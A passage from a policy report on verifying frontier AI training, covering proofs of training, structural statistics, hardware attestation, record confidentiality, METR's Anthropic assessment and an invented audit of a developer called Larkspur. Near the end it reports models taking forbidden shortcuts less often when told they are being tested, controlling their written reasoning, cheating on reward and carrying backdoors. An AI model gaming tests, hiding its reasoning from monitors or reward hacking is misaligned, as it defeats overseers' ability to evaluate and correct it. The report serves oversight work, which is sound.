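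The schedule of proofs includes only ten complete training steps. Proving one complete step takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of training. Proving a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly expose a developer that had falsified 1% of the steps, but it would cost about $14 million, more than the top of the 2–10% estimate. The sample would also have only a 1% chance of catching a single false step. The low estimate is therefore most convincing for a compute cap, where cheating leaves traces throughout the run.

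The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, so it would miss much of current frontier training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the full gradient calculation for a language model in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and they say that failure at that size would mean redesigning the protocol.

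Ordinary hardware faults are another problem. A run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off tampering as more of these errors. These problems make 36 months to a proof of concept look optimistic, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take even longer, six to ten years.

### Certifying directional sharpness

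A developer can avoid most of this work by proving something about a finished checkpoint. The closest existing case to a certified structural statistic is directional sharpness, which Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, introduced in June. It measures how steady a model's sharpness remains during a few extra training steps:

1. Use a public random seed to draw a small batch from the training data.
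2. Measure the loss L on that batch and the sharpness s, which here means the estimated rise in loss from the worst small change to the weights.
3. Record r = s² ÷ L.
4. Update the weights using the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher, then repeat with a new batch.

The result is the standard deviation of log r, usually over five or ten steps. The values of r stay similar from step to step when the model is in a broad, flat region of the loss landscape, but vary widely in a narrow region because the updates push the model onto steeper parts. The default version scales the gradient by the size of each weight to correct for how rescaling a model can distort ordinary sharpness.

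Tan and colleagues tested the statistic on 1,152 image classifiers. Its rank correlation with the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.90, compared with at most 0.64 for older measures of sharpness. The statistic also helped to detect backdoors. Two models had the same accuracy on clean images, but one had learned a hidden trigger from poisoned data. The clean model's directional sharpness was 6% of the backdoored model's, while its ordinary sharpness was 59% of the backdoored model's.

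For VGG-11, a proof of directional sharpness would take an estimated 88.87 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours for a proof of the training itself. Both figures are extrapolated from Kaizen's published proving times. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of steps, since proving the training run would take the equivalent of about 484,000 ordinary step proofs and proving the statistic takes ten.

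The proof assumes that someone has authenticated the training data. Otherwise, a developer could invent data or swap in a different dataset on which its model appears flat. A trusted supplier could vouch for a standard image collection, but a frontier developer assembles trillions of tokens itself, and no outside party can vouch for all of them. The proof establishes only the value of the statistic, so an auditor would have to choose the passing score by testing similar models of known quality.

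VGG-11 is also about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The study includes some tests on language models, but it gives no cost estimates for models larger than VGG-11. Like the other structural statistics, directional sharpness has no established link to dangerous capabilities.

### Proving the loss of a hidden checkpoint

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang et al., October 2026) lets a developer prove a language model's loss to an auditor. The two agree on what to measure, and the developer commits to the checkpoint. The auditor reveals the test text only after this, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The developer then runs the text through the model and proves that the committed weights produce the reported loss. The proof includes no gradients, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training lasted.

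For a 512-token passage, they estimate that producing a proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof could take longer. The system uses a fixed-point copy of the weights and requires the developer to disclose the architecture, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps private.

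This would suit comparing pretraining losses between companies. An evaluator could send OpenAI and Anthropic the same new text after both had committed to their models, and neither would have to let the evaluator run its pretrained model. A test of 10 million tokens contains about 19,500 passages of 512 tokens. For a 13-billion-weight model, each passage takes 131 seconds to prove, so the whole test would take 30 days on one A100 chip, or a day on 30 of them. Committing to the weights also takes 124–142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate held for a model with 405 billion weights, the commitment would take 14 to 16 hours on one chip. The developer could reuse it for every later proof about the same checkpoint.

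The proof doesn't reveal where the checkpoint came from. A developer that wanted to appear further behind could commit to an early checkpoint and present it as the end of the run, unless it had already published the hashes of its checkpoints in order.

### Trusting hardware instead

Special hardware could verify a calculation with much less extra computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative.

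| Route | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attested chips | The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in | Near-term for commercial attestation; requires R&D to resist a determined attacker or to vouch for AI training in detail |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | A separate processor in a sealed case counts operations and records hashes, and erases its keys if someone breaks in | Requires R&D |
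| Neutral clusters | Both sides run the checks on a set of chips that they trust jointly | No separate rating; the proof-of-training methods that would use them require R&D |

Attested chips are the furthest along. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode and a built-in key. But in April 2026, Ansari wrote that this mode did not yet work across several GPUs, which rules out attesting a whole frontier run. Even loading Llama 3.1 405B would take at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips. Researchers have also broken similar protections on ordinary processors many times, sometimes by observing side effects such as power use.

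How secure the hardware needs to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, because a national laboratory could probably break the security of any individual chip. Companies trying to avoid domestic rules are more likely to attack the software, and existing features such as signed firmware offer some protection against that. A regulator could therefore start using attested chips well before two rival governments could rely on them.

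Counters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to one estimate that Ansari cites. A neutral cluster, like the one Shavit proposed, can use existing chips, but both sides would have to agree on it. Physical inspection is the only verification method in the taxonomy with an unqualified rating of currently deployable, but inspectors can't tell what a server computed last month by looking at it.

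### Could a developer prove a local learning coefficient?

None of these systems has been used to prove the value of a local learning coefficient, but the resources they need allow a rough estimate of what such a proof would require. Computing the coefficient, like measuring directional sharpness, takes a series of small gradient steps from a checkpoint. The auditor could supply the probe text and the random seed after the developer commits to the checkpoint, so nobody would have to authenticate the training data.

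These estimates are hard to prove because each one takes many steps. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, Urdshals and colleagues used four chains of 100 steps, which took about 3.5 hours on one chip. If a proof took 1,000 times as long, as in low-rank fine-tuning, proving one estimate would take 3,500 chip-hours, or nearly five months on a single chip. The real figure would probably be higher, because the sampler changes all the weights at every step. Proving estimates for 60 checkpoints would take at least 210,000 chip-hours, for a model far smaller than frontier models.

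Proving only a random sample of the steps would take less computation but be less secure. A developer could lower the estimate by moving the weights back towards the checkpoint just once, and an auditor who checked 20 of the 400 steps would have a 5% chance of noticing. The official recipe would also have to specify the arithmetic, because if the proof used fixed-point numbers and the original calculation used floating-point ones, the developer would be proving a slightly different number from the one it had reported.

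The rounding test that Urdshals and colleagues compared with the coefficient looks much easier to prove. The developer could commit to the weights, prove that a second set is a correctly rounded copy, prove the loss of both, and then repeat this with slightly coarser rounding to show where the loss first rises by more than 0.5 nats. This takes three measurements of loss and no gradients, so a system like *zkLLMPoT* could probably be adapted for it. A prefix-matching score for induction heads should be easier still, since it needs only one pass over random tokens and the proof already covers the attention calculation.

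Once a series of coefficients has been proven, finding a stage boundary would take very little extra computation, because smoothing a curve and checking its slope involve only a few hundred operations. But a boundary is a feature of a run, so the developer would also have to prove that the checkpoints came from the same run in the stated order. Published hashes and sampled step proofs could provide good evidence of that. The developer might need only the checkpoints around a boundary to show that it occurred, but showing that no boundary occurred would require a proven coefficient for every scheduled checkpoint, since a single gap could hide the change.

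## Deciding who may see which training records

Until zero-knowledge proofs become practical for frontier models, anyone who checks a training record has to see at least part of it. The rules on access have to differ from record to record, because a competitor would learn very little from a compute total but would get the whole model from a checkpoint.

### What each record gives away

In the table, "hyperparameters" are the settings a developer chooses for a run, such as the batch size, the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

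| Record | To a competitor | To a hostile state | To someone suing the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Rough budget and model size | Roughly how many chips it would need to catch up | Whether the run crossed a legal threshold |
| Final loss | How good the developer's pretraining is | The same | Little |
| Loss curve | Restarts and changes of data; perhaps the learning rate (conjecture) | Whether the model could still improve with more training | When the data changed |
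| Structural statistics | Perhaps the batch size (conjecture) | Probably little (conjecture) | Warnings that the developer ignored (conjecture) |
| Hyperparameters | Much of the training recipe | The same | Little |
| Checkpoints | The model, with clues to its data | A model it can run and strip of safeguards | Whether the model memorised a particular work |
| Training data | What to collect and how to filter it | Websites worth tampering with | Copies of protected works or personal data |

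A regulator deciding whether to publish one figure has to consider which others are already public, because a competitor could combine them. Suppose a competitor knew only that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, which makes the compute 6 × N × 20N for a model with N weights. The competitor would then estimate about 563 billion weights, which is 39% too high. If it also knew the number of training tokens, it could work out the size almost exactly.

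Loss figures also reveal more when combined. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis of the break in OpenAI's trend two days after the company released 13 values. A competitor that also knew the compute behind each model could estimate how efficient OpenAI's methods are. Publishing a chart is no safer than publishing the numbers. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind a chart of loss, model size and compute in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study, refitted the study's scaling law and found mistakes in DeepMind's version.

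A competitor who sees a run's loss curve might be able to work out the developer's learning-rate schedule. The loss usually falls faster when a developer lowers the learning rate late in a run, and Howe Tissue and colleagues showed in 2024 that a formula could predict the loss at each step from the schedule. Working backwards from the curve to the schedule is still conjecture for a frontier run, because data changes and restarts also affect the curve. Smoothing the curve before filing it would hide some of this detail, but also the spikes that an auditor wants to see.

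The strongest argument that structural statistics could leak secrets rests on Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which uses batch size and passage length to predict when induction heads form. Anyone who knew the passage length and when the heads formed could solve the formula for the batch size. A 10% error in the timing would produce an error of about 16% in the batch size. Batch size is a fairly minor secret, and many open developers publish it. A series of local learning coefficients might also reveal when a developer introduced a new technique. But even researchers who have the weights find these coefficients hard to interpret, so a competitor without the weights would probably learn less.

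Lawsuits may be a bigger worry. If a developer logged a sudden structural change and carried on without testing the model, a plaintiff could later cite the log as evidence that the developer knew of a risk. This gives developers a reason not to measure structure at all, which is a drawback of relying on voluntary reports.

The evidence about the other records is firmer. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a customer could spend less than $20 on queries to work out one hidden hyperparameter of two older OpenAI models, the width of their internal layers. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to pick out public web documents that resembled the hidden training data. A pair of checkpoints can therefore reveal more about the data than either one alone. Choi and colleagues designed their memorisation test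 for auditors, but it could also help a novelist check whether a model had trained on her book, and roughly when.

Lists of training data have already been expensive for developers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Such lists can also help attackers. Two large public datasets listed the web address of every image, so someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either one by buying $60 worth of expired domains, as Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023.

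### What the law keeps confidential

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidential filing with a regulator normally preserves that protection, while publication ends it permanently.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, to secure what they receive and to delete it when they no longer need it. These duties cover the technical documentation on training. EU citizens can ask for documents the Commission holds, but the Commission can refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

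California's SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments from the state's public-records act. New York's RAISE Act allows similar redactions. The state's freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

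These redaction clauses let the developer make the first decision about what to withhold. A developer could remove a loss figure from its safety framework as a trade secret, and readers could not tell whether the figure supported the developer's conclusion.

US federal agencies can withhold confidential commercial information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if a company filed trade secrets under a statutory promise of confidentiality and the government then disclosed them, the company could claim compensation. Lawmakers should therefore decide before the first filings arrive which training records will become public.

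A plaintiff can still demand records from the developer itself. In US lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and the judge can limit who sees them. In one copyright case, OpenAI agreed to let the authors' lawyers search its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection.

### METR at Anthropic

The most detailed example of limited access to training records is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

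*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. This was more than METR had expected, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and staff.

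Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public can examine the benchmark evidence, which gives an estimate of 1.9, but this estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A factor of 1.1 is hardly any speed-up, so much of the support for METR's conclusion must come from evidence the public can't see.

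Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

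METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The full version might therefore not have settled the question.

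The assessment still gave the public a more precise figure than Anthropic's documents had. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor can thus correct a misleading impression without publishing the underlying data.

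Anthropic redacted much less in other METR reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto publication, but the company made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, relied on no important redacted information except where noted.

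The most likely reason for the difference is that those reviews mostly concerned how models might misbehave, while the November assessment concerned how well training was going. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already given "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A reporting scheme for training dynamics would require this kind of information, so heavy redaction is likely.

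Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Some later events support Gyges's argument. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

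Still, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an evaluator beholden to the company would have been unlikely to do. The bigger weakness is that METR's access and its right to describe redactions both come from an agreement with the company, though a law could guarantee them.

### OpenAI's decision to publish

OpenAI published its pretraining losses seventeen days after METR's assessment. Pachocki conceded that the losses give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI limited what competitors could learn by publishing one number per model and leaving out the compute, data and settings behind it.

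Anthropic followed within two weeks by disclosing its own losses. It had redacted some measures from METR's assessment, but it isn't public whether loss was among them, so this may not have been a change of mind. Still, a company gives up less of an advantage by disclosing a figure when its rivals disclose theirs. A legal duty that applied to every frontier developer at once would mean that no company within its reach had to disclose first.

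### A form that says too little

The EU's summaries of training data show that a mandatory form can still produce little information. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collects the summaries of 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

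The template offers three size ranges for text data: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top range includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights. Providers answer yes or no when asked whether they used sources such as licensed data, user data and synthetic data, but they don't have to give proportions. A company that licensed one small archive therefore gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

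Some answers are useful. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on user data, while the open and European developers said they had not. But nobody audits the answers. There is also no central register, so Maynard had to search for the summaries one by one.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, are more positive about the form itself. In March they passed four of the five summaries they assessed and gave top marks to the one for the Swiss model Apertus. They mainly complained that they could find no summaries from leading developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had filed by the time Maynard wrote, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. Maynard mostly attributes the gaps to a transition period that gives models already on the market until August 2027. The transition period can't explain why there was no summary for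 Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026.

A form for training dynamics could repeat these mistakes. Everyone would answer yes to "Did you monitor the loss?", and a top compute band of "over 10^26 FLOP" would become as uninformative as "over 10 trillion tokens". Compute bands that kept doubling in size, with no top band, would avoid the second problem. Seven would cover the range from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall between 2 and 4 × 10^25.

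### Ways to limit access

Publicly reporting compute in bands takes almost no work and reveals little to competitors. But it gives an auditor little to check, and a developer just above a boundary has a reason to count its compute in a way that puts it below.

**Confidential filing** gives the regulator exact figures that it can compare across companies. The regulator must pay for secure storage and for staff who understand the files. It also becomes a target, because one break-in could expose every developer's files. In January 2024, attackers broke into a system where the US government's cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that they took any data.

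**On-site inspection** keeps the files inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes evaluators who use the company's equipment and workspace, while Anthropic can require redactions. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier run. The main weakness is that the company controls the machines and can limit what inspectors search for.

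Inspectors also keep notes and remember what they see, so their own security matters. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information even within the organisation. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

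A neutral cluster would let an auditor run a model without relying on the developer's machines. It is the most expensive option, because someone has to build it, guard it and move the weights there. For a company and its domestic regulator, the extra independence may not justify creating a second place from which a thief could steal the model, but rival governments have more reason to accept that risk.

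**Commitments opened after an incident** would keep most records sealed. The developer would publish hashes of its files during training, store the files itself and show them to investigators only if something went wrong. Publishing hashes costs almost nothing, but storing checkpoints costs far more, and regulators would get no early warning of problems. A developer could claim to have lost an embarrassing file, so the law would need to penalize failure to produce a stored file.

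The rule for when investigators may open the files would matter as much as the hashes. If they could do so only after a "critical safety incident" as California defines it, the records of the agents that breached Hugging Face would have stayed sealed, because officials said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. GovAI's proposal to include near misses would work better. Random spot checks during a run would also help, because a hash can't show whether someone falsified a file before hashing it.

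The table combines these arrangements. Regulators would hold hashes of the checkpoints but not copies, because they rarely need to run the model themselves and a theft would do severe damage. The public would learn about structural statistics only when a flagged change had led to an evaluation, since the values would mean little to most readers.

| Record | Public | Regulator | Auditor, on site | Investigator, after an incident |
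|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Band that doubles in size | Exact total, by type of work | Chip logs | Chip logs |
| Final loss | Result on a shared test | Result, with compute and tokenizer details | Supervised repeat of the test | Same as auditor |
| Loss curve | No | Smoothed curve with restarts and data changes marked | Full log | Full log |
| Structural statistics | Whether a flagged change led to an evaluation | Flagged changes and the response | All values and the recipe | All values and the recipe |
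| Hyperparameters | Developer's choice | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints | Hashes | Hashes | Use on the developer's machines | Use on the developer's machines or a neutral cluster |
| Training data | Summary with proportions | More detailed summary | Searches and random samples | Wider searches |

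## Auditing a reported run from start to finish

An auditor who can read a developer's logs and run its checkpoints can test most of what a training report contains, though some results will be far more conclusive than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists facts that outsiders can verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer used and for what, where its training data came from, and whether it followed its declared evaluation procedures. The list leaves out a model's inner workings because the techniques for studying them aren't reliable enough yet. A structural statistic falls between these two categories, since an auditor can confirm its value but not what it means.

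### An invented run

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has pretrained a model called Heron. Both are invented, as are all the figures. Heron has 200 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Larkspur trained it on 20 trillion tokens, in 500,000 steps, on 8,000 H100 chips from 2 March to 1 June. It saved the weights every 1,000 steps and sent the regulator their hashes every week. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $35 million.

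The report makes four claims.

| Claim | Evidence the auditor requests | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Last checkpoint, step log, chip logs, the cloud company's invoices | 4 staff-days |
| The final loss was 1.80 nats per token (0.59 bits per byte) on held-out text | Last checkpoint, tokenizer, the held-out text | 3 staff-days; under $100 of computing |
| No reinforcement learning took place before 1 June | All 500 checkpoints, training data for ten segments, job lists, code, interviews | 20 staff-days; $700,000 of computing |
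| The local learning coefficient changed sharply twice, at steps 140,000 and 310,000, and evaluations followed each time | Sampling recipe, probe data, 100 checkpoints, evaluation logs | 15 staff-days; $20,000 of computing, plus repeat evaluations |

The auditor calculates the compute total from the numbers of weights and tokens and gets the same 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkspur logged 17.5 million chip-hours, which implies an ordinary utilisation of 39%.

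The invoices then arrive and cover 9,600 chips, or 21 million chip-hours. The utilisation check can't show which total is right, because the larger one implies 32% utilisation, which is also ordinary. But the extra 3.5 million chip-hours could have trained a second model with 40 billion weights on the same 20 trillion tokens. The auditor therefore asks for a list of every job on the other 1,600 chips. If those chips ran evaluations and small experiments, the auditor can accept Larkspur's claim. If Larkspur can't account for them, the auditor should confirm the total for the declared run only and publish the size of the gap. Even a complete list would leave out any chips that Larkspur rented from another company.

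The auditor can check the final loss by repeating Larkspur's measurement. A server with eight chips can run 10 million tokens through Heron in about 20 minutes. If the result is 1.80, the reported loss is right. A result of 1.84 would probably mean that Larkspur had reported the loss of a different checkpoint, or an average of several, and the auditor would ask which.

A correctly computed score can still overstate the model's ability if the held-out text leaked into the training data. To test for this, the auditor runs Heron and an older open model on the held-out text and on a similar text that people wrote after Heron's training ended. Suppose the older model scores 0.64 bits per byte on both, while Heron scores 0.59 on the held-out text and 0.63 on the new one. Some of the held-out text was then probably in Heron's training data. This conclusion depends on the two texts being alike, which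 the auditor has to judge by reading them.

**No reinforcement learning before 1 June.** This claim matters because the reported loss is supposed to describe the model before reinforcement learning. It is also the hardest of the four to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the general problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. A country can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

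They describe three ways inspectors cope, and all three apply to Larkspur. Inspectors start from what the other side has declared, so the auditor restates the claim in a positive form: every change to Heron's weights before 1 June came from a declared pretraining step. Re-executing a segment tests this directly and costs about $70,000. But if Larkspur had hidden reinforcement learning in one of the 500 segments, ten random checks would miss it 98 times out of 100. The auditor can cheaply measure how far the weights moved in all 500, though a short stretch of reinforcement learning might not move them enough to stand out.

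Auditors also look for omissions from the report. For example, reinforcement learning needs programs that generate answers and score them, so auditors search the code and job lists for such programs and ask staff when they first used them.

Finally, the auditor accounts for the run's chip-hours, since their total is known. Suppose 175,000 chip-hours, 1% of the run, remain unexplained. If they were used as efficiently as the rest of the run, and the model trained on one in ten of the tokens it generated, they would be enough for reinforcement learning on about 46 billion tokens. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so the actual number would be lower, but even 4.6 billion tokens could change how a model behaves. Accounting for chip-hours can therefore rule out a large hidden pretraining run much more convincingly than hidden reinforcement learning.

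Testing Heron's behaviour would not settle the matter. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If Heron had this skill on 31 May, it might have learned it from its pretraining data. Larkspur's claim would then be literally true, even though Heron had inherited some effects of another model's reinforcement learning. The report should include how much model-generated text the data contained and which models produced it.

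**Two structural changes.** By reporting two changes, Larkspur implies that nothing else crossed its limit. The auditor can test this by recomputing the whole series of 100 checkpoints for $20,000, less than a thousandth of what the run cost. Rechecking only the four checkpoints on either side of the flagged changes would cost about $800, but it wouldn't show whether there were others. A third jump above the limit would be a serious finding. If the series matches, the auditor compares the hashes and dates in the evaluation logs with the flagged checkpoints, because Larkspur might have tested the wrong checkpoint or tested the right one a month later.

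The auditor should also repeat some of the evaluations. A model halfway through pretraining mostly continues text, so testers have to give it examples or a little fine-tuning before it will attempt a task. If they do this badly, the model will score low on abilities it has.

A good score from a finished model could mean that it behaves well or that it recognises when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). The post describes these results as very tentative, and a half-trained checkpoint may be worse at recognising a test than a finished model.

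A clean result also covers only the tests that existed at the time. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its written reasoning, which outsiders hadn't known because the benchmark for it came out after the model. If Larkspur keeps its checkpoints, the auditor can run newer tests on them later.

### Runs that nobody declared

All four of Larkspur's claims could be true even if a second, undeclared run was taking place elsewhere. An auditor has to examine the whole company to look for such a run.

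Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 chips, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year. Even a thorough auditor who accounts for 97% of those chip-hours would be missing 26 million, enough to train Heron again with a third of them left over. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, the auditor would have to account for more than 99%, and that percentage rises with the size of the fleet.

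Harack and colleagues note that even someone with a lot of data on hardware use will struggle to tell what kind of work the chips were doing, which is one reason to require declarations as well as logs. A developer could also split a run into a thousand small jobs across several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume as a worst case that this will reduce efficiency only slightly, though they don't predict that it will become practical. They suggest testing a random selection of small jobs, which should be enough to expose a major evasion.

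The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer could also rent computing in a country with weaker rules. Under one scheme it describes, developers would notify a government before a large run, and cloud companies would check that notice before supplying the chips. This would catch a developer that rents from a participating company, but not one that uses its own chips or rents elsewhere. The Board's brief also recommends protecting whistleblowers. That may be the most useful measure against undeclared runs, because a frontier run needs many engineers, and any of them could report it.

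How much of this is possible today depends on who is checking whom. Harack and colleagues conclude that rival states can't yet verify detailed rules about what happens inside each other's data centres. They think an emergency programme could cover a few important sites in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including military secrecy. A domestic regulator can subpoena invoices and interview employees, so it could start with the methods used on Larkspur.

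### Is the audited model the one people use?

Post-training changes the weights of the last pretraining checkpoint, and the company may then compress them to save memory, so the model that customers use won't have the same hash as the audited checkpoint. The auditor needs a record of every step between the two, with a hash of the weights before and after each step. If Larkspur released three versions of Heron in a year, each would need its own record.

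Even after an audit, the company might serve a different model. *Beyond Training* lists lying about which model is deployed among the threats a regulator should plan for, and notes that the company serving a model is often not the one that trained it. None of the 20 mechanisms it reviews is adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources.

A simple test would help check whether an ordinary company is serving the model that was audited. The auditor opens several customer accounts, sends a few thousand prompts, and compares the answers with those of the committed weights under the same settings. Rounding differences will change some of the words, so the auditor first has to measure how much the answers differ between two copies of the committed weights. The accounts must not look like an auditor's, or the company could route them to the audited model and everyone else to another.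 The auditor also has to keep testing after the release date, because a company can change the model without changing its name. Publishing a hash as part of each version's name would at least commit the company to a particular file, which an investigator could demand later.

### Choosing what to measure

Larkspur fixed its sampling recipe before the run began, but it could have experimented on a small pilot model first. Suppose it tried ten probe texts and each had a 30% chance of hiding a real structural change. If the texts were independent, the chance that at least one hid the change would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Larkspur could then commit to a text that hid the change before the main run began, without breaking its own rules.

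Real probe texts would overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but developers have many other choices, including which statistic to report. The auditor should therefore choose the probe data, after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. The auditor should also ask for every structural statistic that the developer calculated during the run and its pilots, including the ones it left out of the report. Each calculation uses chips, so the auditor can check the developer's answer against the job list.

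### What happens after pretraining

Two companies could start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and one could release a model that refuses dangerous requests while the other releases a model that helps with them. The two models' pretraining records would be identical. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team found, for instance, that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers after pretraining, drives the safety properties of Gemini.

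Reinforcement learning can also change a model for the worse in ways that a pretraining loss curve would not show. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained on tasks they could cheat on consistently learned to cheat. Some of these models then behaved very badly in unrelated tests, though not in all of them.

Reports on post-training will need their own records. These could include how often a trait such as cheating appears, measured at regular points in reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper came out on 3 December, so it is too early to base a reporting rule on it, but it addresses why a model is becoming more likely to misbehave, which matters more to a regulator than most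 structural statistics do.

### An accident in Google's training

Google's October 2026 disclosure of a training mistake shows what a written account can add. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of cheating. The model therefore lost reward for mentioning shortcuts as well as for taking them.

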